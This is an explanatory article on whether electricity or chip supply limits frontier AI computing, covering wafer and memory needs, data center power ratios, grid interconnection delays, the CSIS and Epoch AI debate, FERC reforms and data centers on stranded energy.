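# Energy or chips: which input limits frontier AI, and how export controls and new chip plants could change it

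## What AI computing is made of and how to tell which input is scarce

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the computing that companies use to train them and run them for users. That computing requires both specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a steady supply of electricity to the building that houses them. AI companies have struggled to get enough of both, and people who study the industry disagree about which one is the bottleneck. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits total output, so adding more of any other input doesn't increase output.

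The scarce input has already changed more than once. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from the spring of 2026, Dylan Patel said that chip packaging held the industry back first, then power and data centers, and then the chip plants themselves. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chip plants and data centers and sells the data. Governments need to know which input is scarce because the remedies differ. Faster grid connections or permission to import chips will not add computing capacity if the other input is the one lacking.

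### From wafer to power supply

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a chip plant prints circuits layer by layer. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry, makes Nvidia's and Amazon's newest AI chips on its 3-nanometer family of processes, N3. Printing the finest layers requires an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes at commercial scale. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the DRAM that goes into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. Advanced packaging, which TSMC does with a process called CoWoS, then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

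Patel gives figures for Rubin, the Nvidia generation that began shipping in 2026. One gigawatt of Rubin servers takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from an older 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, so memory uses nearly three times as many wafers as the other two combined. The finished gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion.

Patel's gigawatt refers to IT capacity, meaning enough servers to draw one billion watts before cooling and other losses. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, calculated how much of a data center's power goes to its GPUs, using a site running Nvidia's previous generation at peak power. For every watt the GPUs draw, the whole server draws 1.53. Network switches and other equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for each GPU watt, so GPUs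 use about 40 percent of its power. At these ratios, a gigawatt of IT capacity contains about 0.57 GW of GPUs and needs 1.4 GW at the site.

The last ratio varies. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses 1.2 for hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon. The grid also needs spare generating capacity. Patel cites a planning margin of about 20 percent for PJM, the grid that serves much of the American Midwest and mid-Atlantic. With that margin, 1.4 GW at the site would require roughly 1.7 GW of generating capacity. People quote all these figures in "gigawatts", though the largest is about three times the smallest.

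The stages also take different amounts of time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates the delay at each stage. Patel's figures are shorter, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from Epoch's satellite tracking of the largest sites.

| Stage | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying finished GPUs in bulk | About half a year (Epoch AI) |
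| Data center | Under a year, eight months at the fastest (Patel); 1–2 years (Epoch AI) |
| Gigawatt-scale site | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years (GlobeSt) |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years (Epoch AI) |
| New tools in an existing chip plant | About 2 years (Epoch AI) |
| New chip plant | 2–3 years (Patel); 4–5 years with permits and preparation (Epoch AI) |

Much of the disagreement comes from when each source starts counting. For chip plants, Patel counts only construction, while Epoch AI also counts the permits and preparation that come before it. For data centers, Epoch starts counting when satellite images or permits show work on the land, and it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. This leaves out any earlier time spent on interconnection, the process by which a large user gets permission and equipment to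 join the grid, so a data center counted as taking one year may have involved a much longer wait for power.

Recent chip plants fit the shorter estimates, at least where a foundry is expanding an existing site. According to *台积电法说会*, the Chinese journalist 张's coverage of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, the company announced one more N3 plant in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona plant was finished, and crews were installing tools for production in the third quarter of 2027. So a plant can still be most of a year away from its first saleable wafer when its building is complete.

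A long lead time makes a shortage last longer but does not show that one exists, since a supplier that predicted demand correctly three years ago has enough today. But suppliers have reasons to underestimate demand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that factories for turbines, transformers and switchgear take decades to pay off, so at usual margins they are worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Chip plants carry a similar risk.

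### How much AI computing exists

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that running every AI chip the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, which is close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplied the number of chips by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and losses. The 30 GW therefore covers the whole site and corresponds to roughly 21 GW of IT capacity.

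The figure is also an upper bound, because Epoch counted all chips sold, including some not yet installed, and assumed that they run constantly at full power. Sales for the last quarter of 2025 are partly extrapolated, and the smallest chip makers are left out, though Epoch thinks they would change little. Actual consumption looks much lower. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI servers will use 258 terawatt-hours in 2027. The 21 GW of servers from 2025 would use about 185 terawatt-hours in a year of nonstop running, and the stock is growing fast enough to at least double by 2027, which would raise that to about 370 or more.

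Newer figures mostly measure computing power, which Epoch AI expresses in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that could perform the same number of calculations per second. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and in November 2026 the institute estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Power use grows more slowly because new chips do more per watt, an improvement of roughly 40 percent a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing the growth in capacity by the gain in efficiency suggests that site power nearly doubled in 2026, to around 55 GW. This is a rough extrapolation, but it agrees with the "tens of gigawatts" that Ostrovsky (2026) reported in July in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Patel's count is higher if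 anything, at about 20 GW of new IT capacity in the United States alone during 2026.

### The smaller of two inputs

The simplest useful model treats computing as a recipe with fixed proportions:

usable computing = the smaller of (what the chips allow, what the power allows)

Suppose a firm owns enough chips for 3 GW of IT capacity but has powered sites for only 2 GW. It can run 2 GW, and the remaining chips sit unused. Buying chips for another gigawatt would only double the number unused. If the firm instead added half a gigawatt of powered space, usable computing would rise to 2.5 GW, and another half gigawatt would bring it to 3 GW. More power beyond that would add nothing, because chips would then be the limit.

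The example shows why a company can rationally overpay for generators one year and lose interest in them the next. Patel puts the rental value of AI computing at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt each year. For the firm with idle chips, the first extra gigawatt of power is worth about that much, far more than electricity normally costs, but a second is worth nothing until more chips arrive.

In the model, the supply of chips and the supply of power are each limited by their scarcest input. A chip designer with enough N3 wafers for 4 GW of chips, packaging for 5 GW and memory for 3 GW can ship only 3 GW. A data center needs generation, a grid connection, transformers and cooling, and it can't open until the scarcest of these is available.

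A teaching calculator from Stanford applies the same rule, citing Liebig's law of the minimum, to the growth rates of chips, memory, energy and networks. By default, it assumes that chip production grows 45 percent a year and energy 15 percent, and it labels energy the bottleneck. Its notes describe it as a toy, and this result illustrates an easy mistake, because the slowest-growing input limits computing only if there is little of it to begin with. At those growth rates, a country with 10 GW of power but only enough chips to use 2 GW would stay short of chips for about seven years.

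The recipe is also only approximately fixed, so companies can ease a shortage of chips or power, though not eliminate it. When power is plentiful and chips are scarce, a company can run more electricity through each chip. Patel suggests that doubling the power per square millimeter might yield 20 percent more performance, though it would require more exotic cooling. When power is scarce, a company can use newer chips, which do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2025 while its computing power quadrupled.

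### Signs of scarcity

Companies rarely publish what they are short of, so outsiders have to infer it from traces, and most traces fit more than one explanation.

Idle chips point to a power shortage only when they stay idle longer than installation normally takes, or when their owner says they are waiting for power. Some chips are always waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips as delivered before they are switched on, and notes that installation takes additional time. In a fast-growing industry, that delay leaves many chips idle even without a shortage. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that pace, if every chip took three months to install, about 24 percent of all the computing ever delivered would be idle at any moment. If installation took six months, as Patel says it does at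 some cloud companies, the share would be 42 percent.

A queue shows that buyers want a particular product sooner than they can get it, but substitutes may still exist. Only three companies make the big combined-cycle gas turbines that utilities prefer, and buyers can wait years for one. Yet Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment, including makers of smaller turbines, ship engines and fuel cells. Queues can also overstate demand, because a developer who needs one site may apply for several.

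Prices are evidence of scarcity that is relatively hard to fake. Patel estimates the full cost of an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years and has seen AI companies sign two- to three-year rentals at up to $2.40. An aging chip should get cheaper as better ones arrive, so a rising rent is good evidence that finished computing is scarce. But the rent covers the chip, the building and the power together, so it can't show which of them is responsible. The prices of separate parts are more useful for that, and memory prices had roughly tripled by the time Patel spoke. A flat price doesn't rule out scarcity, though, since TSMC had not raised its prices much even though customers were asking for more wafers than it could make.

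Prepayments and non-cancelable orders are a sign of what a buyer expects to be scarce, often years ahead. According to Patel, Google spent money in 2026 on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, even though its shortage at the time was of its own AI chips, which it could not get enough of to fill its data centers. Early orders can also cause shortages for later buyers. Nvidia committed to N3 wafers well before Google and Amazon did, and got most of the supply.

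Rationing, where a seller turns away a customer who would pay, is the strongest of these signs because it shows both which input is scarce and which firm went without it. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC replied that it might supply 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Patel acknowledges piecing this account together from supply-chain data. Even if such an account is accurate, the buyer may not have had enough power to use what it tried to order.

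The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reported from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call that the company says it checks its customers' finances, construction and power supply before deciding how much demand is real, and that it had sent a team to inspect American sites. TSMC said demand still exceeded supply after those checks, and it expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. Chip shares were falling that day, so TSMC had a strong incentive to sound confident. But it would bear the cost of any plant that turned out to be unnecessary, so its claim deserves more weight than a chip buyer's complaint.

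### Whether energy is cheap, exists and can arrive in time

People who discuss energy and AI often mix up the price, quantity and delivery of electricity. Price matters least because, as Ostrovsky notes, electricity costs little next to the hardware it runs. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power, so a low electricity price alone seldom decides where frontier AI is located.

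Whether there is enough energy depends on generating capacity and on when people use electricity. AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, but data center demand is growing quickly. Data centers of all kinds used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, while overall electricity demand grew 3 percent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The grid has spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build enough plants for the hottest afternoons and leave some idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could free up 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, or about 22 hours of full use, with all of the cuts at peak times. Ostrovsky adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

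Projects stall because electricity can't be delivered to them. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies have run short of connection points to the grid. They have responded with on-site power, which they generate at the data center and use without passing it through the public grid. Electricity can be available but undeliverable. For example, a wind farm has to turn down its output when the lines are full, a practice known as curtailment. The unused energy costs almost nothing, but a data center 500 miles away cannot use any of it. Engineers call this stranded energy. National generation figures and the price per kilowatt-hour therefore cannot settle whether power is a bottleneck this year. A dated connection agreement or a generator on site is much better evidence. The distinction matters less over five or ten years, as builders add lines and plants.

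### Whose bottleneck

A company that rents its computing can run short even when the world has plenty, if it signed too few contracts. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to Patel, Anthropic committed to computing cautiously because it feared bankruptcy. Its revenue then grew faster than it had planned for, and it had to turn to providers it would earlier have passed over. OpenAI signed more deals sooner, and its capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

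Easing one firm's shortage may not increase the world's total computing. Suppose that chip plants are the limit worldwide and that every chip they make is installed and powered somewhere. A new power plant in Texas then lets its owner run another gigawatt of chips, but those chips would otherwise have gone to another buyer, so total computing doesn't change. If powered sites are the limit, the same plant adds a gigawatt of computing worldwide. Companies tend to announce their own gain in both cases.

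Countries differ as much as firms do, partly because governments decide where chips may go. Export controls forbid companies to sell listed goods to certain countries or buyers without permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants permission through export licenses for named sales. American rules also cover many chips made abroad, because the foundries depend on American tools and software. Controls on chips reduce a country's chip supply at once without affecting its electricity, while controls on chipmaking machines work over years by limiting the plants it can build. China is the main target, and the gap in computing is large. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Comparing two sites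 cannot establish which input limits a whole country. When foundries are already selling everything they make, a license that eases China's chip shortage can take wafers from buyers elsewhere, and refusing the license can free wafers for those buyers.

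## Microsoft's idle chips and the American grid

At the end of October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company had AI chips it could not plug in. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, the host had asked him and OpenAI's Sam Altman about Nvidia head Jensen Huang's prediction that there was no chance of a surplus of computing capacity in the next two to three years. Nadella answered that the biggest problem was power and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power".

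Nadella's full answer doesn't clearly show that America is running out of electricity, though people often cite the remark as evidence of that. Tom's Hardware quotes him as adding, "I don't have warm shells to plug into." A warm shell is a data center building that has power and the other necessary services but no computers yet. A company can lack warm shells because either the utility or its own builders are late. Nadella didn't say how many chips were idle or for how long. He was also answering a question about a glut, which gave him a reason to blame idle chips on power rather than on buying too many.

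Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggested that Microsoft had slowed its data center construction earlier that year because it lacked power. The slowdown could also have caused a shortage itself, since a company that slows construction will later have too few finished buildings, however much electricity is available.

### How a data center joins the grid

A developer who wants grid power for a large data center applies to the utility or grid operator, whose engineers study the request. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the steps, which are similar on every major American grid and apply to power plants as well as large users. The engineers first simulate the grid at its busiest hours with the new site added, to find equipment that would overload and estimate what the upgrades would cost. If the developer accepts that estimate, the engineers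 work out the physical connection and send a second estimate. The utility starts building the upgrades only after the developer signs an interconnection agreement.

The studies take so long partly because applying is cheap. Grid operators have traditionally handled requests in order of arrival, so developers apply before they have customers, or in several places for one project. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests they submitted since 2000. A withdrawal can force engineers to redo later studies, because those studies assumed the withdrawn project's upgrades would be built. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Grid operators now study projects in batches and demand larger deposits, but the backlog has kept growing.

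The median power plant waited less than 20 months for its grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports a similar figure from Goldman Sachs, about five years, with 2,600 GW of proposed plants and storage waiting. Data centers wait in a separate queue, so these figures don't measure how long they wait. Power plant delays hurt data centers indirectly, by holding back new supply.

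Figures for data centers are less complete. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, data centers can wait up to seven years for power. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, had requests from data centers totaling 143.5 GW in October 2025, when its record demand was 85.9 GW. If 72 percent of those requests also dropped out, about 40 GW would remain, nearly half of that record.

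A site with an approved connection still needs transformers, which lower a transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, says that high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Horton, who worked in the British government's energy department for eight years, says manufacturers are slow to expand because of an earlier boom and bust. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but then demand disappeared. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, had to close factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

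The last common obstacle is transmission. When the lines are full, grid operators have to run expensive plants close to their customers while cheaper ones farther away stand idle. This cost Americans $11.5 billion in 2023, 45 percent more than the year before. Works in Progress concludes that America has enough electricity for its data centers but can't get it to them. Its evidence is that 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time in 2024. That figure probably overstates what a data center could use, because some of the idle capacity must be solar panels at night.

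### PJM's missing capacity

A grid can have plenty of energy over the year but too few plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoon. PJM, whose territory includes Northern Virginia, tries to prevent this with a capacity market. Through its auctions, power plant owners are paid for promising to be available when demand is high, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. The companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses paid $14.7 billion for this capacity in 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before. In the same year, PJM could not buy enough future capacity to meet the demand it projected.

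That shortfall concerned a later period, and grid planners aim for a reserve above the demand they expect, so nobody lost power because of it. But a thinner reserve raises the chance of emergency cuts if demand grows as forecast and some plants fail in a heat wave or a winter storm. A new data center in PJM can also no longer count on surplus plants, so someone has to build more capacity or agree to use less power at the peak.

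Part of the scarcity may come from PJM's own procedures. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the region rose 76 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Some observers blame PJM's forecasts instead. Texas also has many new data centers, but its pricing relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose much less. PJM is also slow to connect new projects. Works in Progress estimates that the 2025 auction would have cost 63 percent less, or about $5.4 billion, if PJM had connected just 30 percent of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more.

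### The argument that electricity is the limit

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sees the grid's problems as limiting the whole American AI industry. Its 2025 paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing.

CSIS's first argument is that developers care most about "speed-to-power", the time it takes a site to get electricity, and rank it well above the price of power, land or even access to advanced chips. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, rented mobile gas generators in Memphis because a grid connection would have taken too long, even though their power cost far more per unit than the grid's. CSIS also said, before Nadella did, that the biggest cloud companies could not power all the chips they owned, but it gave no figure for how many were idle.

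The second argument is about how much power American plants can deliver when demand peaks. Since 2010, the country's generating capacity has grown by 172 GW to 1,318 GW, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may not be producing when demand is highest. PJM therefore counts only part of each plant's maximum output: 95 percent for nuclear, 84 percent for coal, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. Under those rules, replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS applied the same percentages to the whole country and found that effective capacity had not grown since 2010 and might have fallen. It concludes that the country has practically no spare capacity, so every gigawatt of new data centers needs another gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region.

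According to SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS, more than 80 GW of American data center capacity could open by 2030. CSIS also cites a survey that found over 70 GW of possible new gas plants and reports that developers installed a record 30 GW of solar in 2024. At PJM's percentages, 70 GW of gas counts as about 55 GW, and five more years of solar at the 2024 pace would add nearly 20 GW. The total of about 75 GW is close to what the data centers need, but it assumes that developers finish every gas plant in the survey, and some of the capacity will have to replace old coal plants or supply new factories. CSIS also warned that a gas project ordering its equipment in 2025 was unlikely to open before 2030.

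The xAI example doesn't fully support the CSIS conclusion. xAI couldn't get enough grid power in time, but it got power by paying more, so the grid connection was scarcer than electricity. Northern Virginia's seven-year wait is also a poor guide to the rest of the country. CSIS notes that data centers with no need to be there, such as those for training models, are moving to places where they can get power sooner. Louisiana and Mississippi have attracted multi-gigawatt projects.

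### Epoch AI's reply

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, published by Epoch AI in December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives reasons for this view in a July 2026 overview for Epoch AI, and projects that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current growth continues. That would be a very large addition, since American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025, but Ostrovsky thinks the country will probably manage it.

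One reason is that American electricity generation stopped growing when demand did. Adjusted for inflation, the average price has stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000, but it should have climbed if the industry had lost the ability to build. This is weak evidence, because demand was flat for those two decades and prices can't show how fast companies could build once it returned. The construction boom of the early 2000s is more encouraging, although manufacturers have cut back since then.

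Ostrovsky's main reason is that power costs little compared with chips, and by these figures AI companies could pay much more for it. If a site draws 1.4 GW to run a gigawatt of IT capacity, it uses 12.3 terawatt-hours in a year of constant running. Even at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American household rate, that would cost about $2 billion, compared with Patel's $10 billion for the computing. Paying double that rate for a year would add another $2 billion, about as much as the owner would lose by opening ten weeks late.

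Companies can also pay to generate their own power instead of relying on the grid. Ostrovsky points to xAI, which used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days. Ostrovsky also mentions solar panels with batteries, although today's batteries run down after a few hours. Another option is to divide a training run among regions, so that no single region has to supply all the power. In October 2025, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described how a company could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though they expect companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

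Horton doubts that these workarounds can grow large enough. Solar panels and batteries might supply a 100-megawatt data center, but a gigawatt site with its own power still needs the high-voltage transformers that take five years to arrive. Waits of more than five years are now common for large gas turbines too. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of American data center campuses planned for 2026 were under construction. This shows that developers miss their dates, but a lack of money, permits or chips can delay a campus as well as a lack of power.

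Horton is also concerned with a later period than Epoch AI, mainly the 2030s. If American AI data centers grew from 50 GW in 2030 to 500 GW in 2035, they would use more electricity than all American customers buy now. That growth could be impossible even if Epoch AI is right about 2030. The disagreement between CSIS and Epoch AI depends on how much power companies can get without the grid. If on-site power can grow from hundreds of megawatts to tens of gigawatts by 2030, a seven-year wait for a grid connection only makes power more expensive. Otherwise, the wait limits how much computing companies can run.

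### Using less at the peak

Another way to power more data centers is demand response, in which a customer cuts its use when the grid is under strain. Demand response explains why CSIS finds no spare capacity while Epoch AI finds a lot. CSIS counts what is left at the peak, but a data center that cuts back at the peak can use the plants that stand idle the rest of the year. It may also get connected sooner, because engineers normally assume that a new site will draw full power at the busiest hour, and a binding promise to draw less then can make some upgrades unnecessary.

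Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have 76 GW of room if data centers cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent. That is close to the 80 GW of new data centers in the SemiAnalysis data. At Patel's figure of $10 billion per gigawatt, the cut would cost $25 million a year in lost computing for each gigawatt, while waiting a year for a firm connection would cost 400 times as much.

Operators could make the cuts by pausing training, running on batteries or moving work elsewhere. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that SEAB, which advises the US energy secretary, said operators could send some user requests to regions where the grid is less busy. Users would notice little unless they needed very quick replies. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that flexible data centers could act as a "shock absorber" for the grid and make it easier to add wind and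 solar power. According to Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*, the US needs this flexibility because lines, transformers and turbines will stay scarce for several years even if the government removes regulations that slow building.

However, SEAB said that flexibility does not remove the need for firm power, which comes from plants that can run whenever customers need them. The 76 GW is also a national total, and a site can't use any of it if the nearest line is full all day or its transformer hasn't arrived. Hours of grid strain tend to cluster in heat waves and cold spells, so an operator might have to cut back several afternoons in a row while its customers expect uninterrupted service.

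Power plants already have a similar option, but few take it. In Texas, plants can connect before the utility finishes the upgrades if they agree to shut down when the grid can't take their output. This is largely why the ERCOT queue moves faster than others. Every organized American grid offers a version of this, but developers choose the slower, firm service for 87 percent of the capacity they apply to connect. Outside Texas, a plant that accepts interruptions loses its capacity payments. Data centers don't depend on those payments and lose far more by waiting, so they have a stronger reason to accept interruptions.

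### Federal rules and local opposition in 2026

In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, found that the major grid operators' rules for connecting large users appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). On June 18 it ordered the operators to justify their rules or change them, and Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would otherwise dictate the solutions (Howland, 2026). The Trump administration had wanted more, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, though the Department of Energy (2026) publicly welcomed the decision.

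In July, the electrical engineer Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, predicted that customers willing to cut their use would get power faster. PJM's plan went further and would have curtailed large users that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it on October 9. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commission found the curtailment rule intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. So PJM had too little capacity for its forecast demand but couldn't make new data centers bear the risk of a shortage. FERC has approved a gentler version, a non-firm service for large users, at SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*).

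PJM and the other major operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators proposed rules on flexibility, customers who bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer. Even if FERC approved PJM's plan immediately, the first applicants would finish their review in late 2027 at the earliest and would still have to wait for lines and transformers. The 2026 reforms therefore can't explain any change in that year's power supply, although they could matter a good deal by 2030.

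More states meanwhile introduced special tariffs for large electricity users, and New York put a moratorium on new data centers in July, Horton reports. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a federal moratorium on sites above 20 megawatts. They cited AI's effect on jobs, the safety of new models and the environment, so more grid capacity would not have met all their objections.

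Local opposition may now stop more projects than the grid does. Mills reports that Goldman counted 86 projects that developers canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and directly linked 76 of them to local opposition. The count covers projects, not gigawatts, so a few large sites waiting for power could still account for more capacity than many small ones that neighbors blocked. But a faster grid study won't help a developer facing local opposition. Higher electricity bills can also turn residents against later projects.

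### A national shortage or one firm's mismatch

The idle chips are better evidence of a mismatch between Microsoft's chip deliveries and its construction than of a national power shortage. If electricity had capped American AI computing in late 2025, other companies should have struggled to open new sites too. Yet the computing capacity that OpenAI used roughly tripled that year, much of it in data centers owned by other firms. Microsoft was building several Fairwater data centers with a combined capacity of more than 2 GW, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella*. It had found power for those sites, but its chips arrived before enough buildings were ready for them.

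Slow grid connections make that kind of mistake more likely. A company can buy finished chips about half a year ahead, but it may have to apply for grid power several years ahead, before it knows how many chips it will want. If it guesses too low, or slows construction as Microsoft did, it can't catch up quickly. In Northern Virginia, data centers can wait up to seven years for a connection, so any firm that needs to be there faces a real shortage. For the country as a whole, the evidence from 2025 shows delays and higher costs, but not that electricity determined the total amount of computing. By the spring of 2026, Patel thought chips had become the tighter limit.

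Microsoft's later purchases suggest that construction delays were not its only problem. SemiAnalysis reports that in 2026 the company signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site power, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. If Microsoft had only needed to finish its buildings, it would have had little reason to buy so much generating capacity. But these figures are the equipment's maximum output, and the generators still have to arrive and start running before they can power any chips.

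## Data centers built on stranded wind, solar and gas

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by putting computers next to energy that has too few buyers, such as wind power that transmission lines can't carry or gas that oil companies burn off. This energy is plentiful and can be almost free, but most of the computers that have run on it so far mine bitcoin. AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so the savings from cheaper power usually don't make up for leaving the chips idle for part of the year.

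### Where the spare energy is

Texas has built wind and solar farms faster than the transmission lines to carry their output, especially in the west and the Panhandle, far from the big cities. According to S&P Global's *Renewable energy curtailment offers a surplus opportunity for Texas data centers* (2026), farms on the ERCOT grid lost 9.8 terawatt-hours to curtailment in 2025, about twice as much as in 2020. Data centers on the same grid used roughly 45 terawatt-hours that year.

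Spread evenly over the year, the lost energy would supply a steady 1.1 GW, enough for about 0.8 GW of IT capacity, but it comes in bursts. The loss averaged 2.6 GW in March 2025 and only 0.2 GW in August, when air conditioners used nearly everything the farms could produce. Wind farms have lost 4 to 5 percent of their potential output in recent years and solar farms 5 to 8 percent, so a data center that used only the surplus would be off most of the time. In practice, a developer who builds beside a wind farm also takes power the farm could have sold to the grid.

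Oil wells also produce natural gas, and where no pipeline can take it away, companies often burn it at the site, which is called flaring. They flared 167 billion cubic meters in 2025, worth about $54 billion, according to the World Bank (2026). A cubic meter of gas holds about 10.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. If generators turned 35 percent of that into electricity, the flared gas could supply about 70 GW all year, more than the roughly 55 GW that the world's AI chips needed in 2026.

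American AI companies cannot use most of that gas. Russia, Iran and Iraq flared about half of it (Al-Monitor, 2026), and American export rules keep advanced AI chips out of Russia and Iran. The gas is also scattered among many oil fields, and a single well rarely has enough for a large data center.

### What developers have built

The main projects differ a good deal in what their computers do. Sizes are in megawatts, and the status is as of late 2026.

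| Project | Size | Work and customer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's flared-gas units, seven US states and Argentina | Over 250 MW | Mostly bitcoin, some AI | Sale to NYDIG announced in March 2025 |
| Soluna's Dorothy 1 and 2, Texas wind | 98 MW | Bitcoin | Operating |
| Soluna's Kati 1, Texas wind | 83 MW | Bitcoin, with Galaxy as first customer | Opening in phases during 2026 |
| Soluna's Dorothy 3, Texas wind | 50 MW | AI, with ChronoScale as likely tenant | Planned |
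| Applied Digital's Ellendale campus, North Dakota | 400 MW | AI, leased to CoreWeave | About 250 MW in service |
| Crusoe's Goodnight campus, Texas wind, gas and grid | About 1,000 MW | AI, for Google | Under construction |

Crusoe, founded in 2018, made the largest attempt to run data centers on flared gas. It put generators and small modular data centers in oil fields, and by March 2025 it had installed more than 425 of these data centers, according to Crusoe (2025). They averaged about 0.6 MW each, enough for three of Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks. A gigawatt would take about 1,700 of them. In seven years they used nearly 22 billion cubic feet of gas, 0.4 percent of what the world flared in 2025 alone.

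Crusoe's flare-gas units first mined bitcoin, and some later ran AI jobs. Contrary Research traces the company's AI cloud to 2022, when it installed a few GPUs at a remote site in Montana. As its AI business grew, Crusoe agreed to sell the flare units and its bitcoin mines to NYDIG, a bitcoin firm, and kept the business of building large AI data centers. According to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025), its campus at Abilene, Texas, is near plenty of wind power but also has a 1.2 GW grid connection and gas turbines for backup.

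Soluna, which builds data centers beside wind and solar farms, has stayed closer to the original idea. Wang (2026) reports in *Soluna energizes first phase of 83 MW bitcoin mining expansion* that Kati 1, in South Texas, took the company's total capacity past 200 MW. Nearly all of that capacity is for bitcoin mining. In an older list of Soluna's sites published by North American Clean Energy, the only site meant purely for AI was a planned 2 MW project.

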